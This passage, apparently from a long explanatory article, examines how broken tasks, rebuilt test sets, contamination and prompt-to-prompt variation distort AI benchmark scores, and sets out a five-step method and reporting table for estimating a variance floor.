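Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 agents on both the original suite and the repaired one, Terminal-Bench 2.1. Scores rose by up to 12 points, though the two weakest agents scored lower. The pass rates for individual tasks imply an average gain of 13.5 points on the repaired tasks, or about 4 points on the whole suite. Five tasks account for about four fifths of this net gain. On one of them, writing a program that works in both C and Python, the pass rate rose from 5% to 80%. Repairs also lowered some pass rates, including one for a typesetting task that fell from 53% to 37% because a fault in the old version had let wrong answers pass.

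Increasing the number of tasks from 89 to 8,900, with the same mix of defects, would reduce the standard error of absolute scores from about 5 points to half a point, but scores would still be about 4 points too low. An error of 4 points may seem tolerable with 89 tasks because the standard error is larger.

Comparisons between agents were more stable than the scores themselves. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.958 (95% interval 0.881 to 0.979), and no agent moved more than three places. A straight line fitted to the scores has a slope of 1.04, with a typical gain of about 4 points for an agent at 50% and about 5 for one at 70%. Because these gains are similar, they nearly cancel when agents are compared. Exceptions still matter when agents' scores are close. Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness scored more than 7 points above the line and climbed three places.

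The correlation is also weak evidence of how well a completely new suite would agree with the old one. The two versions share 61 unchanged tasks, and the agents differ widely in ability, which makes similar rankings more likely.

Careful teams can repair the same tasks differently. The AI company Z.ai had earlier corrected 11 of the same tasks, but Buchanan and colleagues used its fixes for only four. When instructions and tests disagreed, Z.ai changed the instructions to describe what the tests check, which can give away part of the answer. Terminal-Bench 2.1 more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution.

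One mistake can also affect many items. Buchanan and colleagues applied their method to 34 tasks from a draft of another suite, Harbor-Index, and the suite's team reviewed the same tasks by hand. Two bugs in shared grading code affected 13 of the 34 tasks.

### When nearly a third of the tasks are broken

Other coding benchmarks have had problems like Terminal-Bench's. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that flaws remained in that suite even though three experts had independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems to select its 500. OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in 2026 after an audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and researchers counted 200 broken tasks, while experienced software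 engineers counted 249.

The best pass rate on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At 80.3%, the ordinary standard error is 1.5 points, far smaller than the possible effect of the defects. Tests that require unstated details lower the score, and tests that check too little raise it. Both kinds probably matter, because if 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that fails fewer than 20% of all tasks must pass at least a third of the broken ones. OpenAI doesn't report the pass rate on a repaired suite, so even the direction of the net error is uncertain.

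### Test sets rebuilt by the original recipe

Anthropic's summary of Miller's paper says conclusions should generally hold on a new suite whose questions have the same difficulty distribution. Several groups have tried to build such a suite, but matching the difficulty distribution is hard.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using the original photograph sources and labelling instructions. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a set of new problems designed to match GSM8K. The last column shows how much a score would typically change by chance alone if the items in both sets were drawn independently from the same population.

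| Original | New items | Change in score | Standard error from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 photographs | −3 to −15 points | 0.5 to 1.1 points |
| ImageNet | 10,000 photographs | −11 to −14 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 1,205 problems | from slight gains to −8 points | 1.6 points at a score of 80% |

Chance can't explain the ImageNet drop, which is more than 20 standard errors. For GSM1k, chance could explain a 2- or 3-point drop in a single model's score, but not an 8-point drop.

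### Chance, contamination or difficulty

The better ImageNet models lost slightly less accuracy on the new test images than the weaker ones did. Each extra point on the old set corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one, and the order of the models hardly changed. If researchers had tuned their models to the old images, later models should have lost the most, because they came after more years of tuning. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were harder.

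Part of the extra difficulty came from how they matched the two sets. They asked at least ten people whether each photograph showed the intended object, and chose new photographs with a share of yes answers similar to that of the old ones. With so few people, some unclear photographs got a high share by luck. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured the shares again and corrected for this bias. Only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the average 11.7-point drop then remained unexplained.

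GSM1k provides better evidence of contamination. People solved slightly more GSM1k problems than GSM8K problems in 15 minutes (4.4 against 4.1), so the new set was probably not harder for them. Models in the Phi and Mistral families mostly scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time lost few or no points. A model's drop tended to be larger if it assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K test, as it would after seeing that text in training. This relationship accounted for about a third of the variation in ranks.

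*Excess Separability* (2026) objects that a gap like this is equally consistent with memorisation and imperfect matching. The new problems could be harder in a way that the matching missed, and this might lower weaker models' scores more. The link with text probability makes it likely that contamination explains part of the gap, but it can't show how many of the 8 points come from each cause.

GSM-Symbolic shows how the three explanations can get mixed up. It has 50 variants of each of 100 GSM8K questions, and the paper introducing it presented lower scores on the variants as evidence that language models do not truly reason. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models, accounting for the relatedness of variants of the same question, and found a significant change in score for only eight. The variants also contained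 larger numbers than the originals, and after a correction for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight.

The other models' scores may still have dropped, because the comparison uses only 100 original questions, however many variants there are. With Qiu's correlation of 0.74 and a score of 80%, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points even with pairing, so the test would often miss a real drop of 3 points.

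Coding tasks raise the same problem. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) collected newer software issues and found that the same agents scored much lower on them than on SWE-bench. The best agent solved 22.96% of the new issues from SWE-bench's repositories and 18.89% of those from other repositories, although the other repositories were generally smaller and simpler. Models' greater familiarity with SWE-bench's repositories may explain the gap. But if each group had 500 independent tasks, the standard error of this 4.1-point difference would be 2.6 points, and clustering would increase it.

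### An equally good suite by other authors

Recht and colleagues got very different scores from three ImageNet test sets that they made from one pool of photographs. They removed incorrectly labelled images from all three sets and varied only how they used the acceptance rates to select photographs. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test for one set, 3.2 points lower for another and 2.1 points higher for the third. This 14-point range is about as wide as the range among nearly all the neural networks they tested.

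They chose those selection rules deliberately, so the range isn't an estimate of how much suites by independent authors would vary. That would require a standard deviation between suites, which is very hard to estimate from one pair. If two equally good suites differed by 3.6 points, the unexplained part of the ImageNet drop, the estimated standard deviation between suites would be 3.6/√2, or about 2.5 points, ignoring sampling error. At a mean score of 70%, a standard deviation of that size would cap the effective number of items at about 330. But with two suites, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about 1 point to more than 80, even if suite effects follow a bell curve.

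The scores from one suite can't be used to estimate how far an equally good suite by other authors would differ, because they reflect only one set of authors' decisions about what to include, how to phrase it and what to accept as correct. If an evaluator treats the whole suite as a single cluster, Miller's formula gives a standard error of exactly zero. The items' deviations from their own mean always add up to zero, so the products for all the pairs cancel the ordinary variance. Qiu's intervals for a single repository failed every time for essentially the same reason.

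## How an evaluator can measure the floor and decide what to repeat

An evaluator can measure a variance floor and decide what to repeat in five steps:

1. Name the target. Decide whether the score should describe these items or new ones, and one setup or any reasonable setup.
2. List the conditions that the claim should span, such as prompt wordings, judges or harnesses. Hold everything else fixed and record it.
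3. Pick several settings of each listed condition and run the same items under all of them.
4. Estimate how much variance comes from each source.
5. Spend the next part of the budget where it lowers the total variance most for its cost.

The settings in step 3 must be real alternatives. Messing accepts two prompt wordings as alternatives only if they have the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring.

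### Five prompts on the same 500 items

Suppose an evaluator writes five sensible prompts and runs a model once with each on the same 500 items. The mean scores are 70.2, 72.9, 68.4, 71.5 and 67.0. They average 70.0 and have a standard deviation of 2.36 points.

Some of this spread comes from run-to-run variance and item-by-prompt effects. To estimate that part, the evaluator takes each of the 2,500 outcomes and subtracts the item's average over the five prompts, then subtracts the amount by which that prompt's mean differs from 70.0. The squares of what remains, added up and divided by (500 − 1) × (5 − 1), give the combined variance of the item-by-prompt and run terms. Say it is 0.05. A mean over 500 items then has a variance of 0.05/500 from these two sources, which is a standard deviation of 1.0 point. So

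prompt variance = 2.36² − 1.0² = 4.6 squared points

The square root, about 2.1 points, is the floor for a score from a single prompt. Averaging the five prompts divides the variance by five, which lowers the floor to about 0.96 points. Adding items would reduce the 1.0 point of noise but would not lower either floor. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the evaluator should report an upper limit for the floor, because reporting zero would be too optimistic.

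With only 50 items, the noise in each prompt's mean would be 3.2 points, more than the 2.1-point effect the evaluator wants to detect. Messing found that a small pilot gave the same general guidance as a full run eight times its size, but it is easier to rank the sources of variance than to measure a small one.

Repeated runs are also worth checking to make sure each one produces a new answer. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the judges initially returned a stored copy of the earlier answer for 99.8% of the repeats, which made run-to-run variance appear to be zero.

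### How little five prompts reveal

If prompt means follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for their standard deviation depends on the number of prompts as follows:

| Prompts | Interval, as a multiple of the observed standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.3 |

For the five prompts, the interval is 1.4 to 6.8 points. Subtracting the 1.0 point of noise leaves a floor between 1.0 and 6.7 points. The evidence that the prompts differ at all is much stronger, since a spread this large would occur less than one time in a thousand if they didn't. So the evaluator can be confident that there is a floor, but can't tell whether it is negligible or larger than most of the differences people care about.

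Real evaluations often have fewer draws than this. Hardy and colleagues estimated how well two scaffolds would agree in ranking the same models on Online-Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks. They had data from 300 tasks but only two scaffolds, and their estimate was 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58.

### Pooling models

An evaluator can get more information from five prompts by testing several models with them. If the prompts affected six models' scores in unrelated ways, the pooled interval would narrow to between 0.78 and 1.4 times the observed value.

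But a confusing prompt will probably hurt every model, so the models' reactions are partly the same. The evaluator then has to estimate two quantities. The first is a prompt's effect on all models, for which there are still only five draws. The second is how much a prompt helps or hurts one model beyond that common effect, for which the six models provide (5 − 1) × (6 − 1) = 20 independent pieces of information instead of four. Pooling therefore helps most with the second quantity, which is the one that matters for comparing models.

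Pooling also assumes that the models are about equally sensitive, which can be badly wrong. For example, the quotation marks in *Brittlebench* lowered Qwen3 8B's score far more than GPT-5's.

### What a prior adds

A hierarchical model estimates a score for each group of results together with the spread between groups. It pulls each group's estimate towards the overall mean, most strongly for groups with little data. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present a Bayesian framework of this kind from the UK AI Security Institute, with a software package for analysing evaluation logs. They recommend it especially for expensive agent evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

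In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items, so a plain average over all items mostly reflects reasoning. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance is halfway between the scores for the two domains, with an interval wide enough to include both.

A Bayesian analysis also needs a prior, which states how plausible each value is before the data come in. For the spread between the two domains, Luettgau and colleagues used the upper half of a bell curve centred on zero, with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds. Near a score of 70%, that is about 2.1 points. Applying the same prior to the floor in the five-prompt example, and then one five times as wide, gives:

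| Scale of the prior | Median estimate of the floor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 points | 2.1 points | 0.9 to 4.2 points |
| 10.5 points | 2.7 points | 1.1 to 8.1 points |

The lower limit hardly changes, but the upper limit nearly doubles. Five prompts are too few to rule out a floor of 6 points, so only the narrower prior rules it out. Relying on that prior is reasonable if it comes from earlier tests of similar prompts, but otherwise the interval is narrow only because of the evaluator's assumption.

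Luettgau and colleagues accept that priors involve choices, but argue that stating those choices openly lets other researchers criticise them. They also recommend simulating results from the prior to check whether the results look plausible. Evaluators who have only a few draws of a condition should also report the answer under a second, wider prior.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares such models with simpler methods. When the amount of data from an agent benchmark changed, their estimates of the effect of reasoning effort changed a quarter as much as estimates from resampling whole clusters. This stability is useful but doesn't prove accuracy, because a strong prior keeps estimates stable even when the prior is wrong. Hardy and colleagues point out that a prior can produce estimates for weakly supported comparisons, but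 it can't supply evidence linking groups of models and scaffolds that share no tests.

*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes a hierarchical bootstrap, which needs no prior. It draws new sets of scenarios, configurations and runs from the existing results and recomputes the score each time. The method somewhat understates the uncertainty when the original sample is small. For example, resampling five prompts understates the prompt part of the standard error by about a tenth.

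### Deciding what to buy next

To decide what to add next, the evaluator also needs the item-sampling variance. Suppose item success rates have a standard deviation of 40 points, as in the earlier examples. With one prompt, the prompt variance is the largest term at 4.6 squared points, compared with 3.2 for items and 1.0 for everything else. With five prompts, the prompt variance falls to 0.9 while the item variance stays at 3.2, so adding items becomes the priority for a claim about new items.

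The table shows what doubling the number of attempts from 2,500 to 5,000 would achieve. The standard errors are in percentage points.

| Design | For new items and new prompts | For these 500 items and new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Current: 5 prompts, 500 items, 1 run | 2.08 | 1.05 |
| 5 prompts, 500 items, 2 runs | 2.05 to 2.08 | 1.01 to 1.05 |
| 10 prompts, 500 items, 1 run | 1.94 | 0.75 |
| 5 prompts, 1,000 items, 1 run | 1.62 | changes the target |

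The second row gives ranges because an evaluator with only one run per item and prompt can't separate the run term from the item-by-prompt term. A second run is a poor use of resources in either case.

As with the cost rule for runs, the best choice depends on price. For a claim about new items, adding 500 items lowers the variance about three times as much as adding five prompts. The prompts still lower it more per dollar if they cost less than a third as much as the items, which is likely when experts have to write the items.

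Messing tested this kind of rule on MMLU with a pool of 200 questions. After a 30-question pilot, the rule added the remaining 170 questions first, then more prompt wordings. At large budgets, its error was about half that of a strategy that only added questions, which had used up the pool. Running every question three times under one wording gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as the rule's.

Hardy and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole benchmarks. For ranking models across varied agent tasks, they project a reliability of 0.44 from a single benchmark and 0.75 from the same number of tasks spread over nine. Running all nine in full costs more than $47,000. Running about 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144 and give a projected reliability of about 0.71.

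### What cancels when two models share the conditions

If the claim is that model A beats model B, the evaluator should apply the procedure to the difference between their scores under each prompt. Here are two hypothetical versions of model B, both averaging 67.0:

| Prompt | Model A | B, same reactions as A | A's lead | B, different reactions | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2 | 67.2 | 3.0 | 64.0 | 6.2 |
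| 2 | 72.9 | 69.9 | 3.0 | 67.2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 68.4 | 65.4 | 3.0 | 68.5 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 71.5 | 68.5 | 3.0 | 65.4 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 67.0 | 64.0 | 3.0 | 69.9 | −2.9 |

With the first version of B, each prompt shifts both models' scores by the same amount. Each model's score has a standard deviation of 2.36 points across prompts, but the lead is 3.0 points under every prompt. The choice of prompt therefore creates no floor for the comparison, although it does for either score alone. A prompt that describes the task unusually clearly might shift both scores equally in this way.

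The second version has the same five scores in a different order. A's average lead is still 3.0 points, but the lead now varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 4.2 points. This could happen if some prompts request a format that only one of the models was trained to use. An evaluator who used only the first prompt would conclude that A is far ahead, and one who used only the fifth would conclude that B is better. With all five prompts, the 95% interval for the average lead on these items is about ±5.3 points, so the evaluator can't tell which model is better.

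Effects can cancel only if both models were tested under the same conditions. According to Digital Applied (2026), the coding scores in Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 are averages of five trials, but the competitors' scores come from those companies' own publications.

### What a report should state

For the five-prompt example, a short table would be enough:

| Detail | Entry |
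|---|---|
| Target | Average success rate on new items of this kind, under any sensible prompt |
| Items and runs | 500 items, one run with each prompt |
| Conditions varied | Five prompts, with all five scores listed |
| Conditions held fixed | Trained model, temperature, harness, hardware and grader |
| 95% interval without the shared prompt term | 70.0 ± 3.6 |
| 95% interval with it | 70.0 ± 4.2 |
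| Floor for a single prompt | 2.1 points (95% interval 1.0 to 6.7) |

The two intervals are close because the score is an average over five prompts. An evaluator who used only the first prompt would report 70.2 ± 4.0, but the interval for the same broad target should be at least ±5.8.

The report should also say how many settings the evaluator tried, because publishing only the best of the five would raise the score to 72.9. Messing studied this problem on Chatbot Arena, which computes models' Elo ratings from users' votes on pairs of answers. Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 there before launch. If a single judge and prompt replaced the human voters, picking the best of 27 equally good variants would gain a projected 41 Elo points. Averaging over three judges and five prompts would reduce the projected gain to 7 points.

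### What laboratories and evaluators report now

Current reports fall well short of this. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo (2026) found that AI companies that show error bars nearly always plot one standard error on either side of the mean, often without a label. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time, even when it accounts for every source of variance. The only report Arawjo found with labelled 95% intervals was from METR, an independent evaluation organisation.

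Many published error bars also leave out item-sampling variance. Anthropic describes some of its bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", which suggests that they cover only differences between runs of the same items. Messing lists MLE-bench, PaperBench and Vals.ai as using similar intervals, and notes that SWE-bench and Tau-bench report none. OpenAI has also used this method, but cautioned that it "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". None of the ten benchmarks in Messing's survey separated out prompt variance.

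In Anand's audit of papers that use a language model as judge to compare systems, only 46% report any uncertainty, 39% specify the judge's version, and 20% state whether the evaluation was repeated.

Companies have become more open about changes in test conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% intervals for a set of tests with adversarial prompts. It also states that graders and datasets change over time, so scores from earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable. Less than three weeks after publication, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it had run the tests with an incorrect setting. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports a proposal to require companies to explain what changed whenever they revise a published score.
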